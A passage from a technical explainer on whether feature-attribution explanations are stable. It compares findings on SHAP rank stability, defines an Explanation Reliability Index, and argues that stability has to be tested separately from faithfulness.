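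The two results conflict less than they seem to. Among 13 features, two separate swaps of neighbours lower the rank correlation only to 0.989, so the correlation can be that high even when two pairs keep changing places. Caraker and colleagues would call a dataset unstable if it had just one such pair. Padi and colleagues also had far more data, with about 241,000 answers in one dataset and 2.6 million in the other. They used only three seeds and switched off XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns. Caraker and colleagues found that without this sampling, XGBoost produces the same rankings from the same data for every seed.

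### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta and colleagues, in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, combine several kinds of stability in one index. Their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) is

ERI = 1 / (1 + D)

where D is the average distance between the original scores and the scores after a small change. Separate versions cover noise in the input, redundant features, retraining, shifts in the data and successive moments in a time series. An index of 1 means that the scores never change.

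The redundancy version measures how badly IG fails when two copies of a feature are merged and one copy's score is deleted. In the four-feature example with two copies, the remaining score is 0.3 too low, so D is 0.3 and the index is 0.77.

If the distance depends on the scale of the scores, so does the index. Halving all the scores in this example would raise the index from 0.77 to 0.87. A distance based on ranks would avoid this problem, but it would also ignore changes in the scores that don't affect their order.

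Sengupta and colleagues report that gradient-based and Shapley-based methods were often unstable in their experiments, while measures of statistical dependence, such as mutual information, scored consistently higher. Part of that advantage arises because mutual information describes a whole dataset and gives no separate explanation for each input, so a little noise in one input can hardly change it. They include mutual information only as a reference, and they present the index as a complement to tests of faithfulness.

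### Why stability alone proves little

A method that gives every feature a score of 1 is useless, but it gets a perfect ERI in every version of the test because its scores never change. An edge detector's map is almost as stable under small noise, and retraining the network can't change it.

Methods that do use the network can approach this extreme. Kamath and colleagues prove that blurring finished maps never increases the distance between them, whether the maps are right or wrong. Myana and colleagues observed the trade-off in their entropy-based method, where a higher temperature spreads the credit more evenly. Above a temperature of about 3, the maps remained stable but scored worse on removal tests.

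An unstable map can also be faithful. If a tiny change to the input reverses the network's response to a pixel, an accurate gradient has to change too. The same applies when retraining produces a model that relies on a different feature. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested separately from stability. Padi and colleagues removed the features ranked highest by the stable SHAP ranking and retrained, which hurt accuracy more than removing random features. Two other ranking methods did about as well.

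When two models have different attribution maps, a user can test whether the models themselves differ. Suppose one map highlights height in inches and the other highlights height in centimetres. The user replaces the inches with their average value in both models, then separately does the same with the centimetres. If the first model responds only when the inches are replaced and the second only when the centimetres are, both maps are faithful and the difference comes from training. If both models respond equally to both changes, at least one map is misleading.
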